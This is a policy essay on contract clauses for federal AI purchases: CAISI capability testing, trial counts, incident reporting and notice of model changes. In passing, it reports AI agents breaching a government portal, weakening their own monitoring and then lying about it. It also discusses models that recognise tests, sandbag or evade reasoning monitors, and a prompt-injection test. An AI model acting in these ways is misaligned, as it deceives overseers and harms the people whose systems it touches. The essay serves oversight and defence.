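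FedRAMP should therefore leave the judgement to specialists. It could ask a lab to show that CAISI had tested the model now in use and to include the results in its certification package. The rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June make companies responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the whole package, so a lab that left out a bad result would risk its certification. This would work for ChatGPT Enterprise, because OpenAI both makes the model and holds the certification. But when an agency uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon holds the certification and would have to get the results from Anthropic.

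## Writing an evaluation duty

Paragraph (j) of the GSA AI clause already lets the government run automated tests on the AI services it buys. These tests could show whether ChatGPT Enterprise gives civil servants false answers, but probably not whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power company, because the paragraph covers the service with its safety filters on.

To test for dangerous capabilities, GSA would need an additional clause that binds the lab itself. CAISI could do the testing, and it already works with some labs under voluntary agreements. Even a good clause would have limits, because finding a rare failure can take thousands of trials and some models can detect when they are being tested.

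### What paragraph (j) provides

In the text Will quotes, the government reserves the right to assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that in practice the government could run its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on the system as its users have it. The contractor would have to make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for doing so.

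Testing the system in use matters because an agency's service includes more than a model. ChatGPT Enterprise might have access to an agency's personnel files, follow standing instructions that the agency wrote, and pass every answer through a filter, and any of these could change how it behaves. Zava, who recommends that private companies copy the term, suggests trying the testing route during a pilot. A demonstration on a separate connection to the model would not show how the real service behaves.

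The government also needs the right to keep its tests secret, or a lab could train its model to pass them. GSA's March draft would have let officials run benchmarks at any time without disclosing their methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Jenner & Block described similar rights in the June draft to run unannounced tests and use undisclosed benchmarks. Any new safety duty should include both rights.

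Paragraph (j) has some practical weaknesses. It requires the contractor to provide testing tools, but a reseller such as Carahsoft can only pass on what the lab gives it. The phrase "best efforts" also leaves room for argument over how much help is enough. Under metered pricing, the tokens used in a test cost money, and an agency with a tight budget might skip the test if it has to pay for them.

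A contractor could also blame a bad result on the agency's settings. GSA's final clause partly deals with this. According to Wiley's alert on the clause, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and the necessary technical capability when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model.

### The "unbiased AI principles"

The reference to ideological content comes from the July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which sets out two "unbiased AI principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers.

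The White House budget office issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to tell agencies how to apply the principles. An agency may ask a vendor for the results of bias evaluations, or for benchmark scores on honesty, helpfulness and accuracy, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Depending on how it plans to use the model, the agency may also ask what kinds of output the safety filters block, whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the vendor used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

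The budget office has accepted that a buyer may ask how a lab trained and tested its model, which is a useful precedent for a safety duty. But the evaluations Fox Rothschild lists measure the quality of a model's answers, so a lab could supply all of those scores without revealing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

GSA's March draft followed the executive order closely. MeriTalk reported that the draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas". The final text keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but drops nearly all of the neutrality principle. Will reports that the clause no longer lists the principles, so a contractor asked for documents or testing methods tied to them would have to consult the executive order.

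Tillipman told Will that the order limited how much GSA could change. Part of the difficulty is that testers can check whether Claude gives the right date for an act of Congress, but they may disagree about whether its summary of the act is ideological. ACT (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked GSA to make the principles clearer, and a test for dangerous capabilities needs to be equally clear.

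### Task, behaviour and capability tests

An agency needs different tests to find out whether ChatGPT can process benefit claims, whether it lies, and whether the underlying model could help a terrorist. The table gives an example of each.

| Test | Question | Example | Does paragraph (j) cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Does the product do the agency's work well? | Give it 500 old benefit claims with known duplicates and count how many it finds | Yes |
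| Behaviour | Does the service act honestly and safely? | Check whether it claims to have finished work that it skipped | Yes, if testers can automate the test |
| Capability | What could the underlying model help a skilled person do? | See whether a version without safeguards can break into a copy of a utility's network | Only in part |

Agencies are usually the best judges of task tests because they know what a correct answer looks like in their own work. Behaviour tests need more expertise but still concern the delivered service. For instance, a tester can give Claude for Government a document containing a hidden instruction to email an agency's records to a stranger, and check whether it obeys.

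In principle, the government could add cyberattack skills to its "other factors" and test for them under paragraph (j), but the result would be hard to interpret. If ChatGPT Enterprise refused 1,000 requests to help with an attack, its safeguards would have worked on those requests, but the model might still be able to carry out the attack. Someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model's weights could then use that ability.

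The word "automated" also limits paragraph (j). One of the best ways to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give volunteers a difficult but harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Human experts can also guide a model past a step where it would otherwise get stuck. Neither method is an automated assessment, so an AI lab could say that paragraph (j) does not require it to help with them.

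### Who would do the testing

Agencies could do some of this work on USAi, GSA's shared platform. GSA launched it in 2025 as an "evaluation suite" where staff could compare models before buying them, and it was free to agencies at the time. GSA said agencies could use it to measure performance and identify each system's strengths and limitations. The platform offers chat, coding and document summaries, and its dashboards track how people use them.

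USAi is well suited to testing models on specific tasks. A benefits office could run the same 500 claims through several models and see which did best. But if an OpenAI model did well on USAi, that would not prove that ChatGPT Enterprise was equally reliable, because ChatGPT Enterprise may have different filters and instructions. The agency would still need to use paragraph (j) on the product it bought.

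In March 2026, GSA and CAISI agreed to improve the testing on USAi. According to GSA, CAISI was to provide tools, advise on choosing benchmarks and interpreting results, and help GSA test models in real federal work. The two also planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's notice of the agreement, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), lists performance, security and functionality as what to evaluate. It also describes plans for methods to check a system before an agency deploys it and tools to measure its performance afterwards.

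That agreement should help agencies that can't afford their own AI specialists, but it mainly covers choosing and using products. It is unclear whether the partners have published any of the promised guidelines or any test results since March.

CAISI also has agreements with the labs themselves. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after public release. That access is closer to what a capability test needs. However, the labs made these agreements voluntarily, and an agency that buys Claude is not a party to them, so it can't insist on a test or demand the results.

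A contract could add the missing requirement by making the test a condition of the sale. GSA could use CAISI, which the labs already know, instead of building a new testing organisation.

### A model clause for capability tests

The clause below is one way to do this. "Developer" means the lab that trained the model, so the lab would have to accept the clause in writing even if the agency bought the model from a reseller.

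1. The Developer must let CAISI test any model that it is paid to supply for use under this contract, directly or through another company, if CAISI has listed the model for testing. CAISI will test whether the model could substantially help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.
2. The Developer must give CAISI access to the model with its normal safeguards and to a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. It must let CAISI read the model's full recorded reasoning. The Developer will host both versions and provide them free of charge.
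3. Access must begin at least 30 days before the Developer offers the model to the Government. If CAISI has not reported within those 30 days, agencies may start using the model while CAISI finishes.
4. Before testing, CAISI will publish the level of capability at which it requires extra safeguards. It may keep the test questions secret.
5. CAISI will send its full findings to the Developer and will tell agencies what they need to know to decide whether to use the model. It will not share the findings with resellers or the Developer's competitors.
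6. If the model reaches the published level, the Developer must show CAISI that its safeguards would prevent misuse through Government accounts. The Government may suspend use of the model until the Developer has done so. Reaching the level is not a breach of contract. Refusing access or misleading CAISI is.

CAISI is a better tester than a private firm that the lab chooses and pays, since such a firm would have a reason to be lenient. If each agency did its own testing instead, Anthropic might have to arrange dozens of similar tests, and more people would handle questions about how to make weapons.

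CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a lab might fear that officials would use a test to punish it. The clause therefore specifies the dangers CAISI may test for and requires CAISI to publish the standard in advance. CAISI would also need enough staff to test every model it lists, and it should probably list only the most capable ones.

Labs would be most likely to resist the term that requires access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They might worry that this version would leak, so the clause lets them keep it on their own computers. They could also object that no agency is buying that version. GSA could reply that people get around safeguards, including on government accounts, and that it needs to know what they could do once they have. Linking the test to government accounts also strengthens GSA's case under the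 Property Act.

The 30-day period need not delay anyone if the lab gives CAISI the model before releasing it to the public, as planned under the 2024 agreements. If the lab waits until release day, agencies will get the model a month after everyone else. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to federal customers one day after its public release, so a month's wait would be a noticeable change. Some delay is worth accepting for a model that might help with a serious attack, but agencies shouldn't have to wait indefinitely because CAISI is short of staff. Testing a replacement for a model already in use raises separate questions about notice.

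CAISI would have to choose the capability level carefully. A score of 80% on a multiple-choice biology exam is easy to measure but is weak evidence that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Completing a simulated attack on a company's network without human help is a more informative threshold, if CAISI describes the network and its defences. CAISI would also have to update the level as models and defences improve.

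Publishing the full evaluation results would be unwise because a detailed report on where a model gives useful advice about pathogens could help someone misuse it. An agency can decide whether to buy the model without seeing its answers, as long as it knows which version CAISI tested, whether that version reached the published level, and whether the safeguards held up. A reseller needs to know only that it may sell the product.

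A lab breaches this clause by obstructing the test or failing to protect a dangerous model, and GSA can then use the contract's ordinary remedies. A high score is not a breach, because the government may want very capable models. A model that can find flaws in a power company's software can also help the company fix them. If GSA terminated a lab's contract for building such a model, labs would have a reason to hide what their models could do.

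These terms would not cover a model that a lab used only internally.

### How many trials are enough

A test can miss a rare failure by chance. Suppose ChatGPT falsely claims to have finished a benefits check in 1% of cases. If CAISI tries 100 cases, the chance that it sees no failures and the model passes would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

To be 95% confident of seeing at least one failure, CAISI needs enough trials to bring the chance of seeing none down to 5%. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of independent trials, the condition is

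(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 1%, this gives 298.07, so CAISI would need 299 trials. The number rises quickly for rarer failures.

| Failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could matter. If each of the 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools made one request a day, that rate would produce about 350 failures a day.

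A contractor could satisfy a contract that requires only "testing" with a test too small to find a problem. For automated behaviour tests, the parties should agree on the failure rate they want to detect and set the number of trials accordingly. Several thousand trials may be practical when a computer can mark the answers, but much less so when each trial takes a biologist an afternoon.

The trials must also be independent. If CAISI asks the same question in 299 slightly different ways, the model may handle all of them correctly for the same reason and then fail on a different kind of question. The trials should cover the range of work that agencies do.

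GSA should also be careful about suspending a model after a single failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. That failure rate might be acceptable for summarizing a meeting but unacceptable for an agent that can delete an agency's records.

A 1% success rate in a capability test is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and the attacker can tell which one worked, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. CAISI should therefore let the model try a dangerous task many times and consider its best attempts as well as its average result.

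### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested. It might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Recent evidence supports this concern. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to passages from the model's system card (the lab's published account of its testing) that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A clean result from a model that can recognize an evaluation is weaker evidence than the same result from one that can't, though neither finding proves that the model would mistreat an agency's data after a test.

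Suppose a model would normally fail in 1% of cases but recognises nine out of ten tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing falls to 0.1%, and CAISI would need 2,995 trials instead of 299 to have the same chance of seeing a failure. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

A contract can make tests harder to recognize. Paragraph (j) helps by letting the government test the service its staff use, where a test can look much like ordinary work. A benefits office could add old claims whose correct answers it knows to a day's new ones, without telling the lab when. It should run these tests on a copy of its database, so that a failed test doesn't alter anyone's payments, and remove personal details the testers don't need.

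The contract could also require the lab to share its own evidence, including how often the model appeared to recognise tests and whether it behaved differently when it did. Testers can then run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model cheats only when those signs are missing, its good scores on the version that has them mean little.

For this work, CAISI needs to see the model's reasoning. Paragraph (f) of GSA's clause gives the government a summary of the steps an AI agent takes, such as the sources it consulted, if the system records them. But Zava notes that the clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary might show that the agent skipped 8,000 claims, but not that it had wondered whether they were real. The model clause therefore calls for the full recorded reasoning, although an AI model may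 recognise a test without writing that down.

With more help from the lab, CAISI could look for hidden abilities directly. The lab could give the model some extra training on a task it had failed. If its score jumped, the model might already have had the ability without showing it. The lab could also alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test, and check whether its behaviour got worse. An outside tester can't do either through an ordinary chat window, so the contract would have to require the lab's cooperation.

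None of these methods can guarantee that a model will behave the same way after the test. GSA should treat a CAISI result as evidence about one version of the model under the conditions tested, and agencies should keep checking the model's work after they start using it.

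## Writing an incident-reporting duty

The GSA AI clause gives a contractor 72 hours to tell the government about a material violation of the clause. But the clause mainly protects government data, and an AI agent can do serious harm without touching any. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, and Australia's government learned of it only in September. The clause would not have required OpenAI to report the breach to a US agency using the same model.

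California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require labs to report some serious incidents to regulators, but not to customers. A contract could require labs to warn the agencies that use a model when it misbehaves elsewhere.

### What GSA requires

GSA's June draft required contractors to report any incident that affected the handling of government data. A contractor would have had 72 hours after discovering an incident to report it, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The report would have gone to its contracting officer and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. The contractor would then have had to send daily updates and preserve its logs for 90 days. Jenner & Block noted that GSA had carried these terms over from the March draft.

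According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft also gave the contractor 72 hours to report any known failure by a company in its supply chain to follow the clause. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote in its summary of GSA's July listening session that commenters found this duty too broad. Their objection was reasonable, because the contractor would have had to report even a supplier that sent some paperwork a day late.

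GSA narrowed the second duty to material violations. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists it as one of the contractor's four main duties but does not list the report to CISA. It is unclear whether the final text still requires that report or, if it does, how it defines an incident.

The difference matters because an incident can happen without a violation. If an attacker used an unknown software flaw to steal an agency's prompts from a contractor that had taken every required precaution, the contractor might not have violated anything. FedRAMP's incident rules would still require the contractor to report the theft, but those rules apply only to certified cloud services.

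Even if the CISA report survived, it would probably still be required only when government data was involved. The June draft defined government data as what the government puts into the model and what the model produces for it. The final text excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the model's outputs. If an agent working for a benefits office tampered with its own action log, the lab could argue that no government data was involved. The office would still want to know about the tampering, because it uses the log to check the agent's work.

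### The OpenAI incidents

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The GSA clause was not yet in force in June. Even if it had been, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach to a US agency with a OneGov order for ChatGPT, because the records were Australian and OpenAI had not violated any term of the American contract.

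The agency would still have had good reason to want a report. An agent that breaks into one government's portal might break into another's, and with a report the agency could have restricted its own agents' network access while OpenAI investigated.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Under the June draft, whether an agency was owed a report on any of these cases would have depended on whose data the agent had affected. The agency would have been owed a report if an agent deleted the agency's files, but not if it deleted a bank's.

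Four days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The final clause would not have required a report to any agency on these cases either, unless the agents had been handling that agency's data, because it generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally.

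OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, but it decided when to do so and how much to say. A lab that kept quiet about similar incidents would look safer to a buyer than OpenAI does. Requiring every lab to report such incidents would remove that advantage.

A proposal made to GSA would have covered much of this. Alston & Bird reports that commenters at the July session, two months before Australia's government learned of the breach, asked GSA to extend incident reporting to "model-initiated behavior" and to the systems labs use to train successor models. In the final text, Will reports no change that adopted the proposal.

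### What the statutes require

California's SB 53 has required frontier labs to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents."

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same threshold | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
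| What the lab reports | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm of specified kinds; some deception of the lab by its own model | Similar to California | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
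| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Medicare breach would probably not have met the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. The law covers theft of model weights and loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

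The agent that lied about weakening OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to being reportable. California requires a lab to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could cite its "benign" explanation to argue that this one did not. California's officials might disagree, but they can't easily challenge OpenAI's judgment if nobody reports the incident to them.

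The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Medicare breach might qualify as serious, although its effects were minor. If the agent was running in a research project, OpenAI could also point out that the AI Act does not cover research and testing on a model before it goes on the market.

None of these laws requires a lab to warn its customers. California may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, so a small federal agency might never hear of it. A contract could require the lab to warn the agency, cover incidents in which nobody died, and let the agency stop using the model while the lab investigated. The contract would still apply if Congress overrode the state laws, unless Congress also restricted purchasing terms.

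### Drafting choices

The reporting duty should apply only to a short list of serious actions, such as breaking into a computer system, switching off monitoring or destroying records. A duty to report every failure would produce too many reports to be useful, since even a rare fault could occur hundreds of times a day across the government.

The clause also has to specify what counts as permission, because OpenAI's agents inferred it from routine instructions. If the clause covered only "unauthorised" actions, a lab could argue that the agent had been told to finish the job and that switching off the monitor was part of that. Requiring *express* permission for the particular action would rule out this argument.

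A 72-hour deadline would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach early. A clock that starts when the lab "determines" that an incident occurred, as New York's will, lets a slow investigation postpone the deadline. It would be better to start the clock when any employee has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. Labs also use automated systems to monitor their agents, and the clock might never start if no one reads the alerts, so the clause should require a person to review serious ones promptly.

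Seventy-two hours is a reasonable deadline for a first report and matches the limit on defence contractors' cyber reports. GSA's January 2026 guide for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information sets a one-hour deadline, according to Mondaq's *New GSA guide imposes strict cybersecurity obligations on government contractors*. An hour can be enough for a lab to confirm that someone has stolen a file, but it is rarely enough to understand why a model did something strange.

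The lab should report incidents directly to the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, argued that most contractors do not control the model. Carahsoft, for example, could hardly have known what OpenAI's agent was doing in Australia.

A contracting officer can suspend a product but may not be able to judge a report about a deceptive AI agent. The relevant expertise is at CISA, whose staff know about security breaches, and CAISI, whose staff know about AI models. Labs shouldn't have to report to all three agencies separately, so GSA could receive one report and share it with the other two.

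When a lab reports an incident, agencies mainly need to know whether the same thing could happen to them and what to do about it. The lab should say what the model did, which version was involved, and whether agencies use that version. It should not have to name the affected customer or hand over its source code or model weights.

Daily updates suit a data breach, because the number of stolen records may change from one day to the next. Weekly updates would be enough for incidents like the monitoring cases, which OpenAI still could not explain when it published them.

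A duty to preserve logs after an incident is useful only if the logs still exist when someone discovers the incident. If a lab deleted its agents' logs after 60 days, it could lose the evidence of a June breach before September. The clause should therefore require labs to keep logs for a minimum period, even when no incident is known.

GSA's privacy terms could also hinder an investigation. Letson and colleagues explained that the June draft required contractors to use technical controls to stop their staff from viewing government data, and to keep that data out of their logs. According to Will, the final text gives security and support providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. An incident clause should state that investigating an incident counts as necessary.

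*Protection.* After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a lab might worry that officials would use an honest report against it. It might also worry that competitors or journalists would obtain the report. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts confidential commercial information, and agencies generally have to warn a company before releasing documents it has marked as confidential. GSA can't create a new exemption by contract, but it can promise to use the existing one.

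GSA can also promise that a prompt, honest report will not count as a breach, but it can't promise that the agency will keep using the model, because the report may show that the model is unsafe. A GSA clause also can't stop the Pentagon from using its own powers against a lab, so some labs will remain nervous whatever the clause contains.

Suspension and capped decommissioning costs would hardly hurt a lab that fails to report an incident if it charges agencies only a nominal flat fee. Crediting the agency when a lab reports late would be fairer, because the agency kept paying for a model it might have stopped using if it had known about the incident. Tying the credit to that loss would also make it easier to defend in court, since judges may refuse to enforce a fixed charge that works as a punishment.

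At ChatGPT's old schedule price of $191 per user per year, an agency with 1,000 users would get a credit of about $32,000 for a report that was two months late, which is too little to matter to OpenAI. If all 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools were using ChatGPT, the credit would be about $111 million, but actual use would be lower. The greater deterrent is that GSA could take a lab off the schedule for deliberately hiding an incident.

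GSA also needs some way to find out when a lab fails to report an incident. It could require a senior executive at the lab to sign a statement every three months that the lab has reported every incident it should have. Knowingly lying to the government in such a statement is a crime, so the executive would have a strong reason to ask the lab's safety staff before signing.

### A model incident clause

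The clause below combines these choices. "Developer" again means the lab that trained the model, and "Covered Model" means any model the Developer is paid to supply for use under the contract, directly or through another company. The term also includes close variants of that model that the Developer uses itself or sells to others.

1. The Developer must report an incident if a Covered Model, anywhere and without express permission for that action, (a) gains access to a computer system or data; (b) disables, weakens or evades monitoring or another safety control; (c) destroys or falsifies important records; or (d) conceals any of these actions. A general instruction to complete a task is not express permission.
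2. The Developer need not report behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, unless the model affects something outside the test. It need not report an incident that could not recur in the Government's service, but it must record its reasons and show them to GSA on request.
3. The first report is due 72 hours after any employee of the Developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. A person must review automated alerts about such behaviour within 72 hours. Shorter deadlines in other rules still apply.
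4. The Developer will report directly to GSA, which will share the report with CISA and CAISI and warn agencies that use the model. The report must describe what happened, the model version, the risk to agencies and what they should do. The Developer will send weekly updates until it has explained and fixed the problem, or GSA agrees that it may stop.
5. The Developer must keep records of its agents' actions for at least one year. Its staff may view Government data when they need to do so to investigate an incident.
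6. Before offering a new model to the Government, the Developer must disclose any incident during training, testing or internal use that it would have had to report if the model had already been covered.
7. GSA will protect reports as confidential commercial information as far as the law allows. A prompt and honest report is not a breach, although the Government may still suspend use of the model.
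8. If a report is late, the Government will owe nothing for its use of the model between the deadline and the report. Under a flat fee, the Developer will credit the ordinary commercial price for that period. A senior executive must confirm every three months that the Developer has reported all incidents.

Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to warn GSA of the Medicare breach within three days of having good reason to suspect it, if the agent involved ran on a model that US agencies were using. It would also have had to report the agents that weakened its monitoring if they ran on such a model. Uncertainty about the cause would not have excused OpenAI from reporting, because the duty depends only on what the model did.

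The sixth term covers models that agencies have not yet bought. For example, if OpenAI knew about its models' attack on Hugging Face before it offered GPT-5.6 to agencies, it would have had to disclose the attack first. GSA can defend this term more easily than a general duty to report on unreleased models, because GSA is asking about the history of a product the lab has chosen to sell.

Labs would probably object most to how broad the first term is, since an ordinary business customer rarely hears about incidents at other companies. Under the second term, they can leave out any incident that could not recur in the government's service, which also keeps the duty tied to what the government is buying. But the lab makes that judgement itself, and it has an interest in deciding that an embarrassing incident could not recur there. GSA should therefore ask to see some of the lab's recorded reasons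 for leaving incidents out, even when nothing appears to have gone wrong.

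## Writing a duty to give notice of model changes

Paragraph (i) of the GSA AI clause requires a contractor to tell the government when a change makes a model less safe or less accurate, but not when a model becomes much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The contractor can also give notice days after agency staff start using the changed model.

GSA could fix both problems by requiring advance notice of planned changes and by treating a large gain in capability as a change. Labs already give their commercial customers advance notice of some changes. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' warning that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026.

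### How the product changes

An agency that buys 1,000 laptops still has the same laptops a year later, but OpenAI can change ChatGPT Enterprise overnight.

Sometimes the lab changes the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without renaming it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that some testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had released the update because other results looked good.

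A lab can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered Grok's system prompt without permission. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

Routing is harder for a customer to see. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router, software that chooses which of several models answers each request. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman said this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. An agency could test a product thoroughly and later find that the router was sending a third of its requests to a cheaper model.

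Paragraph (f) helps somewhat by requiring a summary of an AI agent's steps, including any routing decisions the system records. Zava notes that the contractor must make the summary available through a documented interface. An agency could therefore find out afterwards which model had done the work, but it would get no warning that the routing rules were about to change.

An agency can at least tell when a model has been retired, because it stops working. But the agency then has to switch to another model. A benefits office that has spent months checking how well Sonnet 4.5 finds duplicate claims has to check the replacement too.

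A notice duty should cover all of these changes, so it needs a broad definition of the product. GSA's June draft defined the product to include system prompts, safety guardrails and monitoring as well as the model. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to delete that list and define only the model. A notice duty with that narrower definition would not have covered the change to Grok.

### What paragraph (i) requires

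GSA's first draft, in March, required advance notice of material changes to the AI system or its service providers, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The second draft, in June, required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes (Venable, 2026). The June draft's terms on access to successor models, as the law firm PilieroMazza described them, resemble those in the final text.

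| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change | In advance | At least 30 days before a planned material change | Within seven calendar days of identifying a harmful change |
| Access to the successor | Required | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts to provide 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |

The final clause probably no longer requires 30 days' advance notice. Neither Will nor Zava mentions that requirement when describing the clause, and Zava points out that the seven-day deadline "is not advance warning".

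According to Will, the final notice duty applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces the model's truthfulness or performance. The contractor must describe the change and its purpose, explain how it evaluated the change, and disclose any negative effects it found. This information would help an agency decide whether to suspend a model.

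But the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and recognised it as a problem two days later. If the clause had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 May to notify agencies, and by then it had already withdrawn the update. A lab that did little testing might never identify a problem, and so would not have to report one.

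Paragraph (i) gives more protection when a contractor discontinues or replaces a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency the successor and its documentation while the old model is still available. As Zava warns, "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. It is also unclear who decides whether a version is major or minor.

A weaker rule applies when another company controls a model's retirement, as Anthropic does when an agency buys Claude from a reseller. The contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor model as soon as it is available. The agency gets no minimum testing period.

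### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Suppose two agencies were using Sonnet 4.5 at the time, one under a direct contract with Anthropic and the other through Carahsoft. Suppose also that both contracts already contained GSA's clause, which took effect on 19 October.

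| Date | Agency buying from Anthropic | Agency buying through Carahsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Anthropic announces the retirement | Carahsoft receives Anthropic's notice |
| 7 October | | Last day for Carahsoft to tell the agency |
| 31 October | Last day for Anthropic to provide Sonnet 5.5, if the agency is to have 30 days with both models | No fixed date; Carahsoft provides Sonnet 5.5 when it can |
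| 30 November | Sonnet 4.5 stops working | Sonnet 4.5 stops working |

The agency buying through Carahsoft could lose a week but would still have 54 days to prepare. If it used Claude through a cloud company, the notice might have to pass through two businesses. Each could take five business days to pass it on, and 12 October is a federal holiday, so the agency might not hear until 15 October, 46 days before the retirement.

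The agency with the direct contract would have 61 days if Sonnet 5.5 was available when Anthropic recommended it. The clause alone would have guaranteed only about 30. Anthropic has told developers to expect at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so GSA has asked for less than the company normally provides.

A reseller's delay in passing on the news would hurt an agency much more if the lab gave short notice. Suppose Anthropic announced on a Monday that it would retire a model in ten days. Carahsoft could meet its own deadline by telling the agency the following Monday, which would leave the agency three days to find a replacement.

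New customers can also get less time to replace a retiring model than existing ones. Wilkinson reported GSA's new deal with Anthropic on 27 October. An agency that placed an order that day and chose Sonnet 4.5 would have had to replace it 34 days later. GSA should require a seller to disclose any scheduled retirement before accepting an order.

More time helps only if the agency has its own tests ready to run, as Zava points out. He recommends running the same cases through the old and new models and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task. Under metered pricing, a model that uses twice as many tokens for the same claim can cost twice as much. The agency should also keep its own copy of the tests, because a vendor's testing service can close. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November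 also.

### Hard cases

Suppose OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT Enterprise, and the model's success rate at breaking into a simulated company network rises from 5% to 60%. The model makes no more mistakes than before and refuses harmful requests just as often. Paragraph (i) would not require OpenAI to give notice of the change, because nothing has got worse.

Yet the agency's risk has risen. If attackers hide malicious instructions in 10,000 documents and the filters stop 99% of them, the model will receive 100. About five of those attacks would have succeeded against the old version, and about 60 would succeed against the new one. The agency could argue that its guardrails are now effectively weaker, but OpenAI could reply that it had not changed them.

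Labs can also avoid a duty by calling a change minor. Version numbers are partly marketing, so Anthropic could have called Sonnet 5.5 "Sonnet 4.6" and offered 15 days of testing instead of 30. The same testing period should apply to every replacement, whatever its name.

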